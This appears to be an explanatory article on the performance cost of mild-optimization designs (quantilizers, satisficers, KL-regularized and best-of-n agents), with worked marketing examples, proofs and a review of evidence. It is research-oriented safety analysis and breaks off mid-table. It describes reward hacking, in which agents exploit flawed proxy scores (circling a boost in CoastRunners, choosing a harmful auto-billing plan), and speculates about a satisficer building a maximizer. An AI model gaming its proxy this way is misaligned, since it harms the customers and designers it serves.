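# The performance cost of quantilizers, KL regularization and other mild-optimization designs

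## Mild optimizers and three ways to measure what they cost

Mild optimization means building an AI agent that is designed to limit how hard it pushes up its score. The usual model of an ideal agent in AI research is the maximizer (or full optimizer), which picks the action with the highest expected score it can find. Depending on the design, a mild optimizer instead accepts a result that is good enough, picks at random among good options, or stays close to a way of behaving that its designers already trust. Most of these designs are still mainly theoretical, although the classical recipe for training language models on human preferences includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

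The main practical worry about such designs is that if they perform worse than full optimizers, companies using them may lose customers to less cautious rivals, and the safer designs could disappear. This risk depends on the performance cost, meaning how far a mild optimizer falls short of a full one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, expects a "significant performance cost" from two of the best-known designs because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and concludes that they are unlikely to be cost-effective as a safety measure. It gives no figure, and any figure would depend on what counts as performance.

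### Why an agent might hold back

Designers give an agent a proxy reward to optimize. This proxy only approximates the true reward, which is what the designer or the customer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects well-known cases. A program learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by circling over a single boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for speed grew large legs and then fell over.

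Those failures hurt nobody, but a much more capable system with an equally incomplete goal might, and this is the concern behind mild optimization. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A score can be a good guide to ordinary options and still fail at the top of its range. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Among the outputs the model normally produces, a higher reward goes with a better output. But a maximizer selects the rare third output, which gains 0.02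 of reward over the first and loses 0.5 of acceptability.

Choosing less aggressively makes an optimizer less likely to pick such rare options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a determined search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one.

### Ten marketing plans

Suppose a company asks an agent to choose one of ten marketing plans. The proxy reward is the forecast number of first-month sign-ups, in thousands. The true reward, which the agent does not see, subtracts the customers lost through refunds and complaints. The base policy is the reference behaviour that a mild optimizer starts from or stays near. In this example, it is how often the company's own marketers would choose each plan. For a language model, it is often the model before reinforcement learning. The numbers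 are illustrative.

| Plan | Base-policy probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Last year's newsletter again | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| B. Local newspaper advert | 15% | 2 | 2 |
| C. Trade-fair stand | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| D. Search adverts | 12% | 4 | 4 |
| E. Referral bonus | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| F. Podcast sponsorship | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| G. Free online course | 10% | 7 | 7 |
| H. Half-price first month | 10% | 8 | 7 |
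| I. "Last chance" countdown that never ends | 4% | 9 | 6 |
| J. Enrolling the whole mailing list in a trial that bills automatically | 1% | 12 | −10 |

The maximizer picks J.

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 6 and the agent reads down the table, it stops at F. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea to describe how people decide when they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. His 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, it is reasonable to take the first acceptable one, even though a higher offer might follow. Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. When Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions,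 it cut roughly 10²⁴ legal variations to fewer than 100. According to his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the threshold also changes with experience, rising where good alternatives are plentiful and falling where they are scarce.

The satisficer is a weak safety device because the threshold does not determine which acceptable plan the agent takes. An agent reading the same table from the bottom would stop at J. MIRI raises a related objection in its announcement, that a satisficer might build a maximizer because that is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

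Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper as a more exact version of satisficing. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the base policy's probability, keeping the base policy's proportions. With *q* = 0.2, the agent adds up probability from the highest-scoring action downwards until it reaches 20%. J, I and H supply 1%, 4% and 10%, and half of G's 10% supplies the rest. Dividing each share by 0.2 gives the agent's probabilities, which are 5% for J, 20% for I, 50% for H and 25% for G. Carey's formal definition splits the plan on the boundary, here G, in the same way. At *q* = 1 the quantilizer reproduces the base policy, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base policy might take.

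No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base policy. In the example, Plan J's probability therefore cannot exceed 5%, however high its score. This cap implies Taylor's guarantee that the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the harm from the base policy.

The guarantee is only as good as the base policy, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. It also warns that tightening the setting seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. This happens with the ten plans. Tightening *q* from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the average proxy reward from 8.15 to 9.6 but lowers the average true reward from 5.95 to 2.8. At *q* = 0.01, the agent always picks J.

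The remaining designs need a measure of how far an agent has moved from its base policy, usually KL divergence. For base probabilities *b* and new probabilities *p*, KL divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*b*) over all options, measured in nats. It is zero for an agent that copies the base policy. The maximizer raises the probability of plan J from 1% to 100%, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

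A KL-regularized agent maximizes its expected score minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy, which gives each option a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(score/β). With β = 2, plan H gets a weight of 0.10 × e⁴, or 5.46, and plan J gets 0.01 × e⁶, or 4.03. The weights of all ten plans add up to 21.4, so the agent picks H about 25% of the time and J about 19%. A large β keeps the agent near the base policy, and a small one allows more aggressive optimization, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Whatever the value of β, the agent never picks an option that has zero probability under the base policy.

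Some designers replace the penalty with a KL budget, *K*, the largest divergence they allow. An agent that scores as high as it can within a budget of 0.90 nats ends up with the same mix of plans as the agent with β = 2.

Best-of-*n* is simpler to run. The agent draws *n* outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With *n* = 5, it picks H about a third of the time, more often than any other plan. It picks J only if J is among the five draws, which has a probability of about 5%.

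| Design | Plan picked | Chance of J | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Most often A, B or C | 1% | 0 | 4.34 | 3.90 |
| Maximizer | J | 100% | 4.61 | 12.00 | −10.00 |
| Satisficer, threshold 6, reading down | F | 0% | 2.53 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 | Most often H | 5% | 1.44 | 8.15 | 5.95 |
| KL-regularized agent, β = 2 | Most often H | 19% | 0.90 | 7.93 | 3.03 |
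| Best-of-5 | Most often H | 5% | 0.80 | 7.48 | 5.54 |

The KL-regularized agent stays closer to the base policy than the quantilizer does, yet it picks the harmful plan almost four times as often. Its penalty depends on the average shift across all plans, so one very high score can justify making a rare plan much more likely. The quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become. A small KL divergence therefore does not by itself ensure that an agent avoids the worst option.

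### Three yardsticks

The loss of proxy reward is the easiest of the three to measure, since the agent's own score is always available. By this measure, the quantilizer loses about a third, averaging 8,150 sign-ups compared with the maximizer's 12,000.

Measured by true reward, the same quantilizer scores 5.95, while the maximizer scores −10. A quantilizer can also lose very little proxy reward while gaining a lot of true reward. In the three-output case from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would lose about 0.02 of reward on average and reach an average acceptability of 0.88, compared with 0.4 for the maximizer.

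This result depends on the top plan, J, being bad. If J were an honest campaign with a true reward of 12, the maximizer would get the full 12 and the quantilizer only 7.05. The agent cannot tell from the scores which situation it is in. The choice of comparison also matters. The KL-regularized agent gets 13 points more true reward than the maximizer but still does worse than the marketers it started from.

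The third measure is the number of contests or customers a mild design loses, and only this one bears directly on whether competition would remove mild designs. Suppose one vendor sells the maximizer, another sells the quantilizer, and a buyer tries both and keeps the one with the better result. The buyer's choice depends on what they can observe and when. In 95 cases out of 100, a buyer who looks at first-month sign-ups will prefer the maximizer, while one who waits for the refunds and complaints will prefer the quantilizer. In the other five, both agents pick J and tie.

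Counting wins also hides the size of the gap. If J scored 9.1 instead of 12, the quantilizer's average loss in proxy reward would shrink from 3.85 to about 1.1, but the buyer who counts sign-ups would still prefer the maximizer 95 times in 100. Small differences can therefore decide the outcome where the best performer takes the whole market. Many markets leave more room for weaker performers, though how much is an empirical question. In the theory of organizations that Simon set out in his Nobel lecture, a firm survives if its profits are positive, even if they are not the highest possible.

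### Where the evidence comes from

Proofs can give the exact performance loss from a design, under their assumptions about the score and the base policy. In simulated environments, researchers write the true reward themselves and can measure it alongside the proxy, but the tasks are usually far simpler than anything a company would pay for. Experiments with language models are closer to commercial products, but the true reward is hard to measure except on tasks with checkable answers. Contests between agents in games, sales and negotiations show who wins under fixed rules. Market data show what customers do, but it is hard to find two products that differ only in their degree of optimization.

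Very few studies observe a mild optimizer in a real market. In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* said that nobody had tested most such designs in frontier AI systems, and left open whether they could become competitive. It named one exception, a design that limits how far ahead an agent is trained to optimize and rewards steps that an overseer approves of.

The closest thing to a market test comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to write ads, with a reward based on past click-through rates. The training included a KL penalty, as well as a length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads. For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one trained only to imitate a set of curated ads. The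 click-through rate was 6.7% higher with the KL-regularized model (roughly 3.3% versus 3.1%, p = 0.03), and advertisers who were given it created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

This is good evidence that restrained optimization can be worth more money than plain imitation. It does not show how much the KL penalty reduces performance, because no group of advertisers received a model trained without the penalty. The trial also took place within a single company's product, so no rival vendor could win customers away. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for purchases, the real goal, because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal.

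## Proofs about how much of its own score a mild optimizer gives up

Proofs can isolate the performance lost to a restraint such as a KL penalty, which Meta's trial could not do, by assuming that the optimizer's score (the proxy reward) equals the true reward. Any score that a mild optimizer gives up is then a real loss. This assumption puts mild designs at a disadvantage, because it removes the reward hacking that they exist to prevent. Even so, the loss ranges from modest to enormous, depending mainly on how much better the best options are than ordinary ones.

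### How far each design moves from the base policy

Write *b*(a) for the base policy's probability of taking action a, *p*(a) for the agent's probability, and *H*(a) for the total base probability of all actions that score higher than a. If no two actions have the same score, a quantilizer follows three rules:

- If *H*(a) + *b*(a) is at most *q*, the action lies wholly inside the top fraction, and *p*(a) = *b*(a)/*q*.
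- If the action straddles the boundary, it gets the remaining probability, *p*(a) = 1 − *H*(a)/*q*.
- If *H*(a) is *q* or more, *p*(a) = 0.

When scores are continuous, no single action has enough probability for the boundary to matter. Every action the quantilizer might take is then exactly 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the KL divergence, which is the agent's average of ln(*p*/*b*), equals ln(1/*q*). With a few discrete options, the divergence is slightly lower. For the ten marketing plans and *q* = 0.2, the formula gives 1.61 nats, but the true figure is 1.44 because plan G, on the boundary, became only 2.5 times as likely.

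A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible while keeping every action within 1/*q* times its base probability. It gives the top-scoring action as much probability as this cap allows, then the second, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Compared with the quantilizer, any other distribution under the cap moves some probability from a higher-scoring action to a lower-scoring one.

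A KL-regularized agent has no such cap. Its optimal policy, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take as their starting point, is

*p*\*(a) = *b*(a) × exp(*s*(a)/β) / *Z*

where *s*(a) is the score and *Z* is the sum of *b*(a) × exp(*s*(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is optimal, rearrange the formula to express *s*(a) in terms of *p*\*(a), and substitute the result into the agent's objective. For any policy *p*, this gives

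expected score − β × KL(*p*, *b*) = β ln *Z* − β × KL(*p*, *p*\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p*\*.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the base policy is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives it with a short integral. The calculation is easiest to follow with ranks. Let *u* be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* draws, its density is *n* × *u*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u* over best-of-*n* outputs. The average of ln *u* over those outputs is −1/*n*, which gives the formula.

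Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The agent's KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many draws it takes, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the agent is unlikely to draw the same output twice, which is often the case for long pieces of text but not for yes-or-no answers. For the ten marketing plans, it gives 0.81 nats for five draws, close to the true value of 0.80. For 500 draws it gives 5.2 nats, which is impossible because even picking plan J every time gives a divergence of only 4.6 nats.

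### The most score that a KL budget can buy

If scores under the base policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an agent with a KL budget of *K* can raise its expected score above the base policy's by at most σ√(2*K*).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this in a few lines. Their argument starts from an inequality that also follows from the identity above. Dropping the last term, which can only lower the total, and measuring scores from the base policy's average leaves

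gain ≤ β*K* + β ln(average of exp((*s* − μ)/β))

where μ is the average score and the average on the right runs over the base policy's actions. For normal scores, that average equals exp(σ²/2β²), so the gain is at most β*K* + σ²/(2β). This holds for every positive β, including the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is σ/√(2*K*). At that value each of the two terms equals σ√(*K*/2), and together they make σ√(2*K*).

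A KL-regularized agent reaches this limit exactly. Multiplying a normal distribution of scores *s* by exp(*s*/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence from the original distribution is *K* = σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain in mean score is σ√(2*K*).

The same limit applies to any score whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, with σ replaced by a suitable measure of spread. Mroueh emphasizes that a better algorithm cannot exceed this limit, because it depends only on the base policy and the score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) applies a similar square-root limit to a softer version of best-of-*n* that favours the highest-scoring draw without always choosing it. In the model that Aouad and colleagues study, the amount of preference data behind the score sets a second limit.

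Real scores are rarely exactly normal. The ten marketing plans have a standard deviation of 2.56, so by the formula, a budget of 0.90 nats allows a gain of at most 3.43. The KL-regularized agent with that budget gained 3.59. It exceeded the limit because plan J's score of 12 is further above the other scores than would be expected in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

### What mildness costs when scores are normal

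The table gives gains for normal scores. The KL-regularized agent in each row has the same KL divergence as the quantilizer, and the best-of-*n* agent takes 1/*q* draws.

| *q* | Most that any action's probability can grow under the quantilizer | KL divergence (nats) | Quantilizer's gain | KL-regularized agent's gain | Best-of-*n* gain, *n* = 1/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 2.30 | 1.75σ | 2.15σ | 1.54σ |
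| 0.01 | 100 times | 4.61 | 2.67σ | 3.03σ | 2.51σ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 6.91 | 3.37σ | 3.72σ | 3.24σ |

To compare these gains with a full optimizer's, suppose the agent has a million options, all equally likely under the base policy. The best of a million normal scores is on average about 4.9σ above the mean, so the quantilizer gets 36% of the maximizer's gain with *q* = 0.1, 55% with *q* = 0.01, and 69% with *q* = 0.001.

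The returns to harder optimization diminish quickly. The first tenfold reduction in *q* adds 1.75σ, the second 0.91σ and the third 0.70σ. A KL-regularized agent needs four times the KL divergence to double its gain. Going from 2.15σ to 4.29σ requires 9.2 nats, the same KL divergence as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.0001. Returns also diminish for the maximizer, whose expected gain would rise only from 4.9σ to about 6.1σ if its options increased from a million to a billion.

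Even with diminishing returns, a mild agent can lose most contests against a stronger optimizer. Suppose one vendor runs best-of-100 and its rival runs best-of-1,000 with the same base policy, and a buyer keeps whichever output scores higher. Each of the 1,100 draws is equally likely to score highest, so the rival, which made 1,000 of them, wins 91% of the time, although its average lead is only 0.73σ. By the same reasoning, best-of-*n* beats a single draw from the base policy at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, a limit that Beirami and colleagues prove.

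The quantilizer gives up between 0.35σ and 0.39σ compared with a KL-regularized agent at the same KL divergence. In return, it never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Suppose *q* = 0.01 and an action scores 5σ above average, with a base probability of one in ten million. The quantilizer takes that action at most once in 100,000 decisions. The KL-regularized agent raises the action's probability by a factor of about 39,000, so it takes the action roughly once in 260 decisions. About half of the KL-regularized agent's choices are actions whose probability it has raised by more than a factor of 100, which is the quantilizer's cap.

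Best-of-*n* has a similar cap. It can make an action at most *n* times as likely, because it can choose the action only if at least one of the *n* draws produces it. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under such a cap, so it scores slightly higher than best-of-*n* in every row.

### Heavy tails make caps expensive

In some settings, a few options are worth far more than the rest. The Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe wealth, is a standard model for this. With a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, the probability that a score exceeds *s* is 1/*s*². The average score is 2, and the average within the top fraction *q* is 2/√*q*.

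| *q* | Average score | Share of the maximizer's gain, with a million options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 2 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 63 | 3.5% |

Cutting *q* tenfold now multiplies the average score by about 3.2 each time, so the returns do not diminish. The best of a million options scores about 1,770 on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 gets 3.5% of the maximizer's gain here, compared with 69% when scores were normally distributed.

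The exponential distribution has a fatter tail than the normal distribution but a thinner one than the Pareto. For exponential scores with a mean of 1, the quantilizer's gain equals its KL divergence, so each extra nat adds the same amount and the three settings gain 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. Mroueh gives a general limit on the gain for scores with tails of this intermediate kind, which is the square-root term plus a term proportional to *K*.

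A KL budget behaves very differently from a cap when the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the tail of their distribution shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case an agent can reach any expected score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If the tails are light, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain.

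An agent can raise its average score greatly with little KL divergence by aiming for enormous scores on a small fraction of occasions. Under the Pareto distribution above, the base policy scores over 10,000 once in a hundred million attempts. Suppose an agent raises this probability to 1% and otherwise behaves as before. Scores over 10,000 average 20,000, so the agent's overall average rises from 2 to about 202. Its KL divergence is only 0.13 nats, because it behaves like the base policy 99% of the time. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence would average about 2.1.

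When the score has heavy tails, an agent under a KL limit gives up almost none of its expected score, while a cap on how much more likely each action can become makes it give up nearly all of it. The agent loses so little under the KL limit because the limit barely restrains it, and it can still make certain actions a million times as likely as before. Those actions are very valuable if the score is correct, but this freedom is dangerous if the extreme scores are errors.

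A designer needs to know which distribution a real score resembles. Kwa and colleagues took 16,000 pieces of text from the language model Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a model that predicts how much people will like a text. The scores were roughly normal. The researchers then searched for text with extreme scores. A model that used their best find 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model.

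This suggests that the normal table is a reasonable guide for ratings of that kind. It is weaker evidence about scores based on sales or investment returns, where a few successes may account for most of the total. A finite set of outputs cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range the agent can reach.

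### Long tasks

Many useful tasks involve a series of decisions, and a fixed safety guarantee makes an agent give up more of its score on these than on a single decision. Suppose an agent makes ten independent decisions, and its total score is the sum of ten normally distributed scores. The designers want no complete sequence of actions to be more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy.

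If the agent quantilizes each decision separately, the caps multiply. To keep the total at 100, each of the 10 decisions can have a cap of only 100^(1/10), or about 1.58, so *q* is about 0.63. The agent then only avoids the worst 37% of its options. It gains 0.60σ per decision and about 6.0σ in all.

Quantilizing whole plans works better. The total score of ten decisions has a standard deviation of √10 × σ, or about 3.16σ. Choosing from the top 1% of plans gains 2.67 times this, or 8.4σ, with the same cap of 100. This agent can accept a mediocre choice at one step if the rest of the plan makes up for it, whereas the step-by-step agent must meet a fixed threshold at every step.

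A KL-regularized agent does equally well whether it ranks whole plans or chooses one step at a time. The exponential of a total score is the product of the exponentials of its parts, so choosing each action separately with the same β produces the same distribution over plans. KL divergence also adds up across independent decisions. With a total budget of 4.61 nats, the agent gains 9.6σ in both cases.

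The table extends the example to 100 decisions. The quantilizers keep a total cap of 100, the KL-regularized agent keeps a total budget of 4.61 nats, and the maximizer takes the best of a million options at every step.

| Decisions | Quantilizing each step | Quantilizing whole plans | KL-regularized agent | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7σ | 2.7σ | 3.0σ | 4.9σ |
| 10 | 6.0σ | 8.4σ | 9.6σ | 49σ |
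| 100 | 9.9σ | 27σ | 30σ | 486σ |

The maximizer's gain grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the whole-plan quantilizer's gain grows only with the square root of that number. The quantilizer gives up 45% of the maximizer's gain when the plan has one decision, 83% when it has ten and 95% when it has a hundred.

Designers could avoid this growing loss by keeping *q* at 0.01 for every decision. The agent would then get 55% of the maximizer's gain no matter how long the task is, but the cap on a sequence of ten actions would rise from 100 to 10²⁰.

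Whether that is acceptable depends on how harm arises. If each decision causes its own harm and the harms simply add up, expected harm is still at most 100 times the base policy's. The guarantee fails when harm comes from a combination of ordinary actions. For example, an agent might be able to make ten payments, each of which the base policy would make 10% of the time. Any one payment is harmless, but all ten would empty the account. The base policy would empty it once in ten billion attempts. An agent that quantilizes each payment separately with *q* = 0.1 could empty it every time, because it could make each payment with certainty.

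But choosing in stages can save computing time. Beirami and colleagues discuss a version of best-of-*n* that selects text one block at a time. It generally reaches a similar balance between score and KL divergence with a tenth as many draws.

### A quantilizer as a maximizer with few bits of choice

We can also understand the quantilizer's loss as a limit on how much information its choice contains. A quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer that can use only log₂(1/*q*) bits to specify its action. This limit is 3.3 bits for *q* = 0.1, 6.6 bits for *q* = 0.01 and about 10 bits for *q* = 0.001.

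A maximizer with ten bits can select any of the first 1,024 entries in a long numbered list of actions drawn at random from the base policy, so it picks the best of them. If scores are normally distributed, this gains about 3.25σ on average, compared with 3.37σ for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,024. An eleventh bit doubles the number of entries available to the maximizer and raises its average gain above the quantilizer's.

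The maximizer could instead use its bits to describe an action directly, for example as a short computer program. The equivalence still holds, give or take a fixed number of bits, if the base policy gives any action that takes *n* bits to describe a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. A quantilizer with *q* slightly below 1 in 2ⁿ then does at least as well as the maximizer's best *n*-bit program.

The score gained from ten bits of selection depends on the base policy. If the base policy types random characters, nearly everything in its top thousandth is still gibberish. If it imitates skilled marketers, ten bits are enough to pick roughly the best of a thousand competent plans. Improving the base policy may therefore recover more of the lost score than lowering *q* would.

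Critics can also use the equivalence to argue against relying on quantilizers for safety. If a superintelligent maximizer would be dangerous even when it could send only ten bits, there is a similar reason to worry about a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001. Defenders can reply that the danger depends on what those bits select from. Choosing among a thousand plans that trusted people might have written is different from sending a ten-bit message with any meaning the AI likes.

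A quantilizer can take a lot of computation to run even when it uses few bits. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a natural way to build one is to sample from a generative model, conditional on the result being good enough. The simplest version draws from the base policy until an output lands in the top fraction *q*, which takes 1/*q* attempts on average. At *q* = 0.001, the agent would have to generate and score about 1,000 outputs for each one it used.

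### Satisficers can lose more score but save computing time

No formula gives a satisficer's loss, because the agent may take any option that meets its threshold. In the marketing example, it loses nothing if it picks plan J and 6 points if it picks plan F.

The loss can be calculated if the satisficer picks at random among acceptable options, in the base policy's proportions. Kwa and colleagues mention this agent as one interpretation of their model of optimization. The agent is a quantilizer whose *q* equals the base policy's probability of reaching the threshold. In the marketing example, plans F to J have a combined probability of 33%, so *q* = 0.33 and the agent scores 7.45 on average.

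The designer of a random satisficer chooses the threshold, which then determines *q*. If only one action in a million meets the threshold, the agent can make such actions a million times as likely. The average score also depends on the tail of the score distribution. With normal scores, a threshold 2σ above the mean produces an average gain of 2.37σ, only slightly more than the minimum. With the Pareto scores above, the average is always twice the threshold, so a satisficer that stops at a barely acceptable option gives up half of what a random one would get on average.

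Satisficing can compensate for this loss by needing less computation. Simon suggested this with his chess example, and Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) proved it for certain two-player games in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*. The players take turns moving a token around a network of states. Each move adds a number to a total, which one player tries to keep low and the other tries to make high. Later numbers count for less, because each further step divides them by a fixed discount factor. Optimizing means finding the lowest total that the first player can guarantee. Satisficing means checking whether that player can keep the total within a given threshold.

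The standard way to optimize is value iteration, which solves a one-move game, uses the answer to solve a two-move game, and continues until the result is precise enough. Bansal and colleagues showed that the number of rounds must grow in proportion to the number of states. When the discount factor is a whole number, the total computing time grows with the number of possible moves times the square of the number of states.

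Using value iteration to satisfice doesn't reliably reduce computation. The program can stop early if the threshold is far below the best achievable total, but if the threshold is close to that total, it may need as many rounds as full optimization.

The saving comes from a different algorithm, which tracks how far the running total is from the threshold, scaled up to account for discounting. Once this gap is large enough, the game is decided, because nothing added to the total later can change the outcome. If the discount factor is a whole number, only a limited number of gaps leave the game undecided. The problem then reduces to whether a player can reach or avoid certain states, which a computer can answer in time proportional to the size of the game.

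The tests covered 291 games, the largest with more than 50,000 states, and used a discount factor of 2. The optimizer solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the new satisficing algorithm also solved much larger ones. The satisficer is more useful for those larger games because it finds an acceptable strategy, while the optimizer does not finish.

The proof of this speed-up compares satisficing with one family of optimization methods, so a faster optimizer could narrow the gap. The new algorithm also takes longer as the individual costs get larger, although designers can sometimes rescale them. For long tasks, the most important restriction is that the discount factor must be a whole number. Even the smallest one allowed, 2, gives a cost ten moves away less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one, so the speed-up applies to agents that care mostly about the next few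 moves.

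## Proofs about results when the score is an imperfect proxy

When a score leaves out something that matters, a mild optimizer can get more true reward than a maximizer. In the marketing example, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 gets almost 16 points more. Whether a mild optimizer does better, and by how much, depends mainly on what the score omits and how far designers can trust the base policy.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent capable enough to find the policy with the highest proxy reward does much worse than a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's goals, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot. With random controls, it falls over and lies there, which is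 useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable results. The argument assumes that the present state of the world is far better than most of the outcomes a very capable agent could bring about.

### Taylor's bound on hidden costs

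Call the amount by which an action's proxy reward exceeds its true reward its hidden cost, *c*(a), and suppose this is never negative. Taylor's guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times the base policy's. It follows from the cap on each action's probability, *p*(a) ≤ *b*(a)/*q*. Multiplying both sides by *c*(a) and adding up over all actions gives

sum of *p*(a) × *c*(a) ≤ (1/*q*) × sum of *b*(a) × *c*(a)

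The designer does not need to know which actions carry the hidden cost. In the marketing example, the hidden cost is 1 for plan H, 3 for plan I and 22 for plan J, and it averages 0.44 under the base policy. With *q* = 0.2, the bound is 0.44 / 0.2 = 2.2. The quantilizer's actual hidden cost is also 2.2, because all three plans lie wholly within its top 20%.

MIRI uses the same reasoning to address the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. If the base policy would build one once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would build one at most once in 10,000.

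Taylor also proved that no other design with the same protection gets a higher expected score. The protection is that the agent's expected hidden cost stays within 1/*q* times the base policy's, whatever the hidden costs are. An agent that made any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base policy would break this limit if that action carried all the hidden cost. So no action's probability can exceed 1/*q* times its base probability, and the quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under that constraint.

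A designer who can estimate the base policy's average hidden cost can use the bound to choose *q*. The guaranteed true reward is the average proxy reward minus the largest hidden cost that the bound allows. The table shows this guarantee for the ten marketing plans.

| *q* | Average proxy reward | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 4.34 | 0.44 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
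| 0.5 | 6.48 | 0.88 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| 0.25 | 7.92 | 1.76 | 6.16 | 6.16 |
| 0.1 | 8.80 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.90 |
| 0.05 | 9.60 | 8.80 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.01 (always plan J) | 12.00 | 44.00 | −32.00 | −10.00 |

The best setting is *q* = 0.25, which is far from both imitation and maximizing and gives a guarantee of 6.16. A larger *q* would lower the guarantee because the agent would sometimes pick plan F, which scores only 6. The guarantee would also fall with a smaller *q*, since the agent would pick plan G, which scores 7, less often.

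The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate here. A designer who wrongly estimated the average hidden cost at 0.1 instead of 0.44 would choose *q* = 0.15 and get a true reward of 5.60, about half a point below the best result.

The same trade-off arises with normally distributed scores. If the hidden cost averages 0.01σ under the base policy, the guaranteed true gain is largest, at 1.94σ, when *q* is about 0.026. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 gains 3.37σ in proxy reward, but its hidden cost could be as high as 10σ.

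A KL-regularized agent has a weaker guarantee. With β = 2, it makes plan J about 19 times as likely as it is under the base policy, so in the worst case its hidden cost is also about 19 times as high. Its guaranteed true reward is about −0.35, although its average proxy reward of 7.93 is almost the same as that of the quantilizer with *q* = 0.25.

Taylor's optimality result assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the hidden costs lie. A designer who knows that the highest scores are the least reliable can do better by excluding them. An agent that picks only between plans G and H gets a true reward of 7.

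### When the score leaves out benefits

Scores can omit good things as well as bad ones, so Carey treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus an omitted part that can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the omitted part averages at least −*k* under the base policy. Which design has the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the omitted part can be for any single action.

| Limit on the omitted part | Design with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
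|---|---|---|
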